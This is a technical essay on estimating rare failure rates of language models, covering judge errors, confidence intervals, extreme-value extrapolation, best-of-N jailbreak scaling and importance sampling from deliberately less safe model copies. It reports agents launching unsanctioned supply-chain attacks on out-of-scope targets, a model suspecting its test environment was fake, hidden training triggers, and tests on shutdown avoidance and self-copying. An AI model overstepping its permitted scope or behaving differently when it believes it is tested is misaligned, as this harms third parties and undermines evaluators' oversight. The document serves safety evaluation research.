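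The correction also assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same in the test as when they were measured. A judge may make more mistakes on some models' writing styles, or on some classes of prompts, than on others.

People can instead check everything the judge flags. Reading 1,090 outputs is feasible, and reliable readers will remove the false positives. But the ten failures that the judge missed remain among nearly a million unflagged outputs, and someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any. Reviewing the flagged outputs therefore gives a trustworthy lower estimate of the failure rate. How far the true rate lies above that estimate depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is hard to measure when failures are rare.

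In a simulation, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 and 73 in 54,218 tasks. If each flag came from a separate task, Astra's flag rate is 0.063%, with an exact interval of 0.043% to 0.088%. That interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. A false-positive rate of just 0.05% would account for 27 of the 34 flags. If 27 of Sol's 73 flags were also false, the real failures would number 7 for Astra and 46 for Sol, a larger proportional improvement than the raw counts suggest. If the judge misread one model more often than the other, the improvement could be smaller or absent.

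### An interval on a current result

UK AISI's tests of unrequested attacks are easier to interpret because the rates are much higher. AISI ran these tests after a real incident. It had run one cyber security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The exact interval for 10 in 122 is 4% to 15%. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, but the interval counts runs because actions within a run are not independent trials. The runs used several models, so the result isn't the failure rate of any one of them.

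In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour safely by giving models hard security challenges in simulated environments, with a list of permitted targets. The models could not reach any real system. Some tried to get harmful code into an outside software project that was not on the list, and a run counts as a failure here if the model made such an attempt. The safeguards OpenAI uses to block such behaviour were off, so the test measured the model rather than the product customers use.

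GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, failed in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, set aside the ten in which Astra had failed most often in early testing, and ran the other 90 five times each to measure the overall rate. That design implies 450 runs each for Astra and Sol, but no whole number of failures out of 450 gives 29.2%, so a few runs are probably missing. The older GPT-5.5 failed in none of its runs, but it faced only some of the scenarios.

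Astra failed in 131 of 450 runs, which gives an exact interval of 25.0% to 33.5% for its failure rate. Sol failed in 28 of 450, which gives 4.2% to 8.9%. Both intervals treat the runs as independent, although each scenario was run five times. In the worst case, each scenario would either always or never lead to an attack, and the 450 runs would give only as much information as 90 independent trials. Astra's interval would then be about 20% to 39%. The gap between Astra and Sol would still be about four standard errors, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain Astra's higher failure rate.

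Järviniemi and colleagues later repeated the test on the full 100 scenarios, running each scenario three times for some models and five times for others. The table gives exact intervals for four of the eight models, first counting each run as an independent trial, then counting each scenario as a single trial. The true uncertainty about scenarios of this kind lies between the two.

| Model | Runs | Failures | Interval, runs independent | Interval, one trial per scenario |
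|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27–38% | 23–42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5–10% | 3–14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0–0.7% | 0–3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 0–1.2% | 0–3.6% |

Chance alone could explain why Astra's rate was 32% this time and 29% before. Another likely reason is the ten scenarios that the researchers had set aside, on which Astra failed in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. If the 100 scenarios were those ten plus the same ninety as before, where the rate was 29.2%, the weighted average would be 31.5%. Even a small change in which prompts are counted can move a rate by a couple of points.

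A change in wording moved the failure rate much further. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the ten scenarios to make clear that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and failures fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The new rate of 8% is far below the exact interval for the original wording, which is 37% to 66%. That interval was still valid for the original class of prompts, but the added sentence created a different class.

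There is also uncertainty about what the runs measured. Many ended because the model used up its budget at an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced more failures. In the repeat test, Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol. A model that treats a simulation as fake may behave differently in a real setting, and more runs of the same simulation would not show whether it does.

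### Why testing alone runs out

Engineers have had a version of this argument about safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, where the usual target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure. Running continuously, one copy of the system would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need 34 years.

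Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several less reliable programs as a way around this. Suppose two separately trained language models each fail on one prompt in 1,000, and the system causes harm only when both fail. The system's failure rate is one in a million if their failures are independent, but one in 1,000 if both models fail on the same prompts. Showing that they fail together only once in a million prompts takes about three million trials without a joint failure, as many as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that there was no good reason to assume it without experiments.

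Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the case in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results of the trials. Starting with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that the next $m$ trials are clean after $n$ clean ones is

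$$\frac{n+1}{n+1+m}.$$

After 1,000 clean trials, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,001 will be clean and only a 0.1% chance that the next million will be. Roughly, a clean record is good evidence for about as many future trials as it contains.

Bayesians reply that nobody should start from complete ignorance. An evaluator may have evidence from earlier models, from the way the developer built this one or from analysis of its weights, and a prior can include it. The simplest way is to treat that evidence as equivalent to a certain number of trials without a failure and add them to the real ones. But to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million such trials in total, so one with 100,000 real trials needs background evidence equivalent to another 2.9 million. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence makes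 it possible to establish higher reliability, but not high enough for the most demanding targets.

Evidence from earlier models is especially risky to use as a prior. Someone who had given GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs full weight in predicting the failure rate of its successor, Sol, would have expected about one failure in Sol's 500 runs. Sol failed in 7% of them, or about 35, and the prior would have given a result that bad a probability of less than one in ten billion.

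Suppose instead that an evaluator can defend a 50% probability that the model practically never fails on the class, but otherwise has no idea what the failure rate is. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $n$ will also be clean is at least 83%, however the remaining 50% is spread over other rates. The probability that a future run will be clean stays at or above 50% for any practical length, whereas with the uniform prior it falls towards zero as the run gets longer. The evaluator would have to justify the initial 50% with an argument about the model itself. Trials can't justify it, because a model with a low but unacceptable failure rate would usually also produce a clean run of any practical length.

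## Extrapolating from observed trials to rarer failures

Counting failures discards information about how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts can each produce 100 harmless replies even if one has a query-level risk of one in 1,000 and the other one in a trillion. Measuring those risks shows how close the model came to failing and how steeply the risk rises among the worst prompts. An evaluator can then estimate how often failures rarer than any observed would occur, assuming the rise continues in the same way beyond the data. Engineers make a similar assumption when they use a few decades of tide records to design a sea wall for the worst storm in 1,000 years.

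### The statistics of extremes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem resembles the central limit theorem, but applies to the largest value instead of the average. If the distribution of the largest value, suitably rescaled, converges as the sample grows, the limit is a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

A companion theorem covers all the values above a high threshold $u$, not just the largest. Under broad conditions, the amount $y$ by which a value $S$ exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

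$$P(S-u>y \mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard classification. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values are relatively common. If $\xi$ is negative, the values have an upper limit. If $\xi=0$, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail, where each equal increase in $y$ cuts the share of remaining cases by the same factor. The logarithm of that share then falls in a straight line, and extending the line gives estimates for larger values.

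Both theorems describe a limit. An evaluator cannot use them to determine which $\xi$ applies to a given model, or how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be reasonably accurate.

### A forecast of the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues assume the exponential case. They start by measuring the query-level risk $p$ of each of $m$ evaluation prompts. Because these risks cannot exceed 1 and may span many orders of magnitude, they convert each one to a score,

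$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which can take any value and rises with the risk. They then rank the scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score higher than each. A common rule gives the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores a share of $i/(m+1)$. Finally, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts:

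$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}, \qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Suppose an evaluator tests 999 prompts. The riskiest has $p=10^{-4}$, the tenth riskiest has $p=10^{-6}$, and the ten highest scores lie on a line. The estimated fraction of prompts at least as risky is one in 1,000 for the riskiest and one in 100 for the tenth. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63, so the line has $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$. Extending it to one prompt in a million gives a score of −1.00, which corresponds to a risk of 6.5%.

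A shortcut is to multiply the exponent of the risk by the same factor at every tenfold step. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 changed the exponent from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. On a straight line, that factor stays constant, so the next exponents are −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19. In general, $-\log p_n$ is proportional to a power of $n$, which is why Jones and colleagues call the pattern a power law.

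The forecast also gives an estimate of the tail's contribution to the failure rate $R$. If the line holds, prompts riskier than the one-in-1,000 level contribute about 1.2 failures per million queries, while the rest of the riskiest 1% contribute about 0.1. Most of this estimate therefore comes from the extended part of the line, where there are no data.

The choice of $\xi=0$ therefore matters. The table uses the same two measured risks, at one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000, and changes only the assumed shape.

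| Assumed shape of the tail | Risk exceeded by 1 prompt in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded ($\xi=-0.2$) | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Exponential ($\xi=0$) | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Heavy ($\xi=0.2$) | 0.01% | 0.8% | 17% | 71% |

Ten scores are too few to tell which row is right, since the standard error of $\xi$ estimated from them is roughly 0.3. Jones and colleagues support the exponential case partly by analogy. A model's prediction error falls as a power law when it is trained for longer, and drawing more prompts in search of the worst one is a little like training for longer. The analogy makes the assumption reasonable to try, but whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

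### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast failures in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, the "failure" was one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. In other tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions.

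The baseline fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest risk on any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
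| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure, one output per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: highest risk under any instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of instructions with a risk above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line is clearly more accurate than the normal curve, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest risk for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so for the average to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Larger evaluation sets helped, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. The very small errors on the highest multiple-choice risk are less impressive because many of those risks were already large in the evaluation set. When no risk in the evaluation set had exceeded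 50%, the line's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the normal curve.

The line underestimated the highest risk of dangerous information in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal curve. Its errors were therefore more often overestimates, which are safer.

Producing a specific sentence is a narrow definition of failure, so Jones and colleagues also sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. They drew 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 where failures were scarce, and made forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts. The average error was only 0.17. When the highest risk was below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast also exceeded 50% three quarters of the time. But 100 outputs are too few to distinguish a risk of $10^{-4}$ from zero, so this method works only where some prompts already cause failures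 fairly often. Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts from risks they had estimated by reweighted sampling.

The method is meant for larger scales than any of these tests reached. The largest forecasts of the highest risk were for 90,000 prompts, and Jones and colleagues could check them only because that many prompts are practical to run. They expect the line to continue to millions or billions of prompts, but they have no data at that scale.

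### Many attempts on the same prompts

An evaluator can also extrapolate from a few attempts on each prompt to many. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* examines data from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who made repeated attempts to get harmful answers to 159 prompts from several leading models. Let $F_k$ be the share of prompts with at least one failure in $k$ attempts. For most of the models,

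$$-\log F_k\approx c\,k^{-b},$$

where $c$ and $b$ are constants. When $F_k$ is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of prompts that have not yet produced a failure, so that share falls as a power of $k$.

The power law is surprising because the chance that a single prompt with risk $p$ has not yet produced a failure falls exponentially with the number of samples. According to the paper, the riskier prompts fail early, and enough prompts with tiny risks remain to slow the fall of the average. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of prompts near zero risk is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits this explanation. All of its prompts produced a failure within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very resistant prompts, and its curve fell faster than any power law. *More Bang for the Buck*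 (2026) reaches the same general result for tasks that a model tries to solve.

Success after thousands of attempts depends on the most resistant prompts, whereas the line in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues depends on the opposite tail, the riskiest prompts.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* turns the pattern into a forecast. It fits a beta distribution to the number of failures on each prompt in $n$ attempts, then predicts the share with at least one failure in $N$ attempts:

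$$\hat F_N=1-(1-F_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 60% of prompts have failed after 100 attempts and $\alpha=0.4$, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In the paper's experiments, such forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

Simply drawing a straight line through the early results is much less reliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the share of prompts without a failure may be the sum of two power laws, one of which is invisible at first. Suppose the share is

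$$\frac{0.9}{k}+\frac{0.01}{k^{0.1}}.$$

The first term makes up over 90% of the total up to the tenth attempt. A power law that matches the first and tenth attempts predicts that 0.012% of prompts will still resist after 10,000 attempts, but 0.41% actually do, about 33 times as many. In this case, the extrapolation overstates the risk.

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, but focus their attempts on the prompts with the fewest successes so far. Their forecasts matched the results of 10,000 real attempts per prompt more closely than straight-line forecasts did, some of which predicted success rates above 100%. But they note that their estimate may settle on the wrong value even with unlimited attempts, because the true risks need not follow a beta distribution. Their test data also couldn't measure risks below about one in 10,000, so the experiment did not directly check the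 forecasts for the most resistant prompts.

### A bend in the tail and a missing kind of prompt

The two-term curve shows how a second cause can hide behind the first. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out what this does to the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. For large evaluation sets, they show that the error in forecasting the highest score is approximately

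$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G.$$

$T$ is sampling noise. With ten scores and the usual ranking rule, it is positive on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. $C$ comes from any bend in the tail and can have either sign. $G$ appears when the larger set contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that is absent from the evaluation set, and it always biases the forecast downward.

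Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 in the earlier example is of a kind on which the model fails 90% of the time. There is a 98% chance that the 999 evaluation prompts include none of these. If so, the ten highest scores would still lie on a perfect line, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would still be 1.7%. But a set of that size has an 86% chance of containing at least one prompt with a 90% failure rate. These prompts alone add 18 failures per million queries to $R$, roughly ten times what the evaluator would have estimated.

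Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance from the same instructions, so their prompts were probably more uniform than those real users send.

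Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In a test where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The training requires scores from large sets of prompts that include the rare kind, and it produces a different model, so it doesn't measure the original's failure rate.

For an unaltered model, Jones and colleagues propose testing how well each type of extreme-value distribution fits, modelling whether the evaluation set captures the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates. An evaluator can also forecast from part of the data and check the result against the rest. These checks can expose a bend that has already begun within the sample, but not a kind of prompt that is absent from it. The patchy model, which either always fails on a prompt or never does, would also give no near misses to extrapolate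 from. A model with a hidden trigger planted during training could behave the same way.

The argument therefore remains inductive even with extreme value theory. The theory replaces the missing trials with a mathematical assumption about the tail, and the observed trials can support that assumption only for the kinds of prompt they include. If a kind of prompt makes up one in 50,000, an evaluator needs about 150,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. That is more than the 100,000 prompts that the forecast was meant to make unnecessary. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release. Those queries would eventually include the missing kinds, but by then users would be exposed to the failures.

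## Sampling from an altered, less safe copy of the model

An evaluator who has the model's weights can estimate the rate of unseen failures without extrapolating. The evaluator alters a copy of the model so that it fails often, samples from the copy and corrects the estimate for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling and have long used it for rare events in fields such as finance and manufacturing. Several teams have now adapted it to language models.

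### Correcting for the alteration

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the altered copy does. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the query-level risk unchanged:

$$Q(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,J(x,y)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,J(x,y).$$

The last expression is an average over the copy's replies. The evaluator therefore draws $k$ replies from the copy, judges each one and calculates

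$$\hat Q(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i), \qquad w(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

If the copy gives a harmful reply 5,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that reply counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. These fractions are almost exact because each model can compute its probability of giving a finished reply in one pass. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every failure the original can.

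Suppose the original fails on a prompt with probability $10^{-4}$, the copy fails half the time, and every failure has a weight of $2\times10^{-4}$. In 500 draws the copy fails about 250 times, which gives an estimate of $250\times 2\times10^{-4}/500=10^{-4}$. The relative error, meaning the standard error divided by the true rate, is about 4.5%. With 500 naive draws from the original, the relative error is about 450%, and 95% of such tests would find no failure at all. Naive sampling would need about 5 million draws to reach a relative error of 4.5%.

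A perfect copy would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every sample's weight would then equal $Q(x)$, so one sample would be enough to find it. But nobody can build that copy without already knowing $Q(x)$.

### Why the weights vary in long replies

Real weights are far from equal. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out, the weight of a reply is a product with one factor for each token:

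$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

Small differences between the two models therefore accumulate. Yang and colleagues also split the error into a part that comes from too few failures and a part that comes from uneven weights. Let $r$ be the copy's failure rate on the prompt, and let $V$ be the variance of the weights among its failures, divided by the square of their average. Then

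$$(\text{relative error})^2=\frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{V}{r}\right].$$

Altering the copy more strongly raises $r$, which helps, but it usually raises $V$ as well.

Suppose the copy still fails half the time, but its probability for each token is about 10% higher or lower than the original's, independently of the other tokens. The logarithm of the weight is then roughly normally distributed, with a variance that grows with the length of the reply.

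| Method, with 500 draws | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Altered copy, equal weights | 4.5% |
| Altered copy, 100-token replies | 9% |
| Altered copy, 400-token replies | 47% |
| Altered copy, 900-token replies | 570% |
| Naive sampling, any length | 450% |

At 900 tokens, the evaluator sees about 250 failures and still gets a worse estimate than naive sampling would. Most tests also underestimate the true rate, because they miss a few replies with very large importance weights that account for much of it.

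### Keeping the copy close to the original

Angell and colleagues make their copy by shifting the model's activations while it runs, a technique called activation steering. It needs no retraining, and a single number sets the strength of the shift. They then use two methods to keep the importance weights under control.

One is mixing. At each step, the probability of a token is a blend of the steered model's probability $q_s$ and the original's:

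$$q_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,q_s+\alpha\,p.$$

Because $q_{\text{mix}}$ is never less than $\alpha p$, no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/\alpha$. Mixing also guarantees the copy can produce any reply the original can.

The other technique is switching, where the altered model writes only the opening of the reply and the original finishes it. Tokens written by the original have a ratio of exactly 1, so they don't affect the weight. In the 900-token example above, switching after 20 tokens would cut the relative error from 570% to about 5%, provided the replies still failed half the time. This is plausible for harmful requests, because a reply that opens by agreeing to help will often go on to help.

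The strength of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point all need values. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. They draw replies under randomly chosen settings, judge them, and weight each failure back to the original model. For each candidate setting $\phi$ they then calculate

$$L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i\mid x)$$

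and keep the setting with the lowest value. This favours a copy that gives high probability to the failures the original is most likely to produce, rather than to any failure at all. One batch of replies serves to score every candidate. They tuned on 10% of the prompts and used the winning setting for all of them. For every model, it gave a smaller error than the fixed strengths they compared it with.

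### What the method found

The method is only useful if models that look safe have small risks worth measuring. Angell and colleagues showed that they do by drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. A fine-tuned judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a failure. The table gives the results for all five models.

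| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more replies per request can also change which model looks safer. With few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 replies per request the order reversed. This happened because Llama has a small risk of answering harmfully on more of the requests. Both rankings are correct for what they measure, but neither ranks the models by failure rate.

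Angell and colleagues checked estimates from 1,000 draws of the altered copy against estimates from the 10,000 naive draws, and most were close. They report matching naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating risks of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. The ideal example needed 10,000 times fewer samples. Uneven weights probably explain part of the difference, and many of the prompts also had risks high enough for naive sampling to do reasonably well.

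The check is weakest for the rarest failures. Ten failures in 10,000 draws give an exact interval of 0.05% to 0.18%, so the reference value is uncertain by a factor of nearly four. The comparison also left out prompts with no failures in the 10,000 draws. A prompt with a true risk of $10^{-5}$ has a 10% chance of producing at least one failure, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The agreement is therefore good evidence for risks of 0.1% and above, but little evidence for risks much below 0.01%.

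Harmful requests suit this method because failing mostly means not refusing. Angell and colleagues also estimated sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 harmless but leading prompts for each. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and another model judged the replies. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger on sycophancy, which was rarer. They needed leading prompts because the risks on typical ones were too small to check by brute force, so the method has not been checked this way on everyday conversation.

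### Small changes in wording

Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could compare many wordings of the same request. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. The estimated risk often varied by several orders of magnitude across wordings of the same request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was $1.3\times10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

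Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the change, but naive sampling confirmed that most of it was real. The test sampled 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase for each of 100 requests. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

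The very low estimates are less trustworthy. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated risk of $5\times10^{-12}$, based on about 500 draws. That shows only that the failures in those draws had tiny weights. If the original model also fails in some other way once in a million replies, and the copy does so no more often, 500 draws would almost certainly miss that failure and the estimate would be far too low.

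Since one wording says so little about the next, Angell and colleagues forecast the worst risk in a larger set. They estimated the risk of all 7,725 paraphrases and put a random 30% in an evaluation set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of those prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts matched the other 70% well. Unlike those of Jones and colleagues, they did not extend the tail with extreme value theory, so they give no chance of a risk higher than the highest one in the evaluation set. The test was easier than it sounds because the 25 paraphrases of each request were divided at random, so nearly all the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. The forecasts and the risks they were checked against both came from importance sampling, so the comparison would not have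 revealed an error common to all the estimates.

### Other teams' tests

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), a competing team, later tested the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used a small story-writing model that produces a toxic ending about once in 80,000 stories. The altered copy produced toxic endings in 45% of draws, but the weights were so uneven that estimates from 14,336 draws had a standard deviation of three times the true rate, compared with 2.4 times for the same number of naive draws.

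Liu and colleagues tested the method of Angell and colleagues on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of 1,024 draws each. The estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. The true failure rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and the same number of naive draws would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% of those rates. The altered copy failed on only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of draws, which made it safer than the original in the first two categories. A copy like that can't help, so the errors probably reflect badly chosen settings more than a flaw in importance sampling, though they do show that the settings are easy to get wrong.

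Liu and colleagues' own method draws every token from the original model. It starts many replies, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies replies that seem more likely to fail, drops some of the others, and adjusts the replies' statistical weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average no matter how crude the grouping is. The errors on the three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%, lower than with the altered copy but not clearly lower than with naive sampling at such high failure rates. On the story task, the best version was about twice as efficient as naive sampling.

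*Iterative Unalignment* does not need examples of the failure, which the method of Angell and colleagues uses to build and tune the copy. For a very rare failure, nobody may have any. Yang and colleagues instead train the copy's weights towards a related signal that is easier to measure, while penalising it for straying too far from the original. They tested over 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ in their most easily verified setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events below $10^{-7}$ fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using only 128 draws. But the tested events were chosen because their true probabilities could be verified, and a harmful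 reply has many more possible wordings.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) does not use an altered copy. Its method repeatedly makes small changes to a reply and accepts or rejects them in a way that favours high scores from the judge. Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$ and found none of them. They attribute this to the small changes, which rarely turn one kind of reply into a very different one.

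Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, avoid the uneven weights by going back to extrapolation. They blend the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions and measure the failure rate of blends that fail often enough to observe. On Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a nearly straight line as the blend approached the original, so they extended the line to the original. Among prompts with no failures in 100 attempts, this method could identify those that would fail within 100,000 about as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times as many attempts.

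It also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri drew those samples from a plain altered copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use. Their score measures whether the prompts are in the right order, not whether the estimated rates are correct. They also note that other models or failures may not give a straight line.

### Between counting and calculation

Importance sampling uses the model's weights to steer the draws towards failures and to compute the exact probabilities needed to correct for this steering. It still requires trials, because every term in the estimate comes from a reply that the judge has labelled.

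Sampling from an altered copy is more robust than a purely structural method because an evaluator can have a mistaken theory of why the model fails, build a poor copy from it, and still get an estimate that is right on average. The mistake does add variance. This would disappear with unlimited draws, but with 500 it can produce an estimate that is too low and looks just like an accurate one.

Suppose a model's $10^{-4}$ risk on a prompt consists of a $10^{-5}$ chance of openly giving harmful instructions and a $9\times10^{-5}$ chance of giving subtly dangerous advice. The altered copy gives openly harmful instructions half the time but dangerous advice no more often than before. A test of 500 draws then has a 96% chance of containing no dangerous advice. In that case the estimate is about $10^{-5}$, ten times too low, yet its apparent error is only 4.5% if the failures in the sample have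 equal weights. In the other 4% of tests, a single piece of dangerous advice has a weight of about 1 and raises the estimate to twenty times the true rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the weights in a sample whether the copy covers failures that the sample lacks.

Liu and colleagues produced this kind of error deliberately. They tuned the altered copy for extremely toxic stories, then reused its output to estimate the rate of stories that were only fairly toxic. The error grew from 3% to 58%, and the estimate was too low. A developer who broadens the definition of harm would need to build a new copy. Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples only from the original model, was much more accurate, with errors of 1% to 2% in the versions that grouped replies by their activations.

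The judge's mistakes can also distort the estimate. An ordinary refusal can have a weight of 1 or more, since the copy seldom refuses. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal in 500 draws, the estimate rises by at least 0.2 percentage points, far more than a true risk of 0.01%. The evaluator can catch some of these errors by rereading the replies with large weights. Rereading won't help with harm that neither people nor the judge can recognise, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce such harm.

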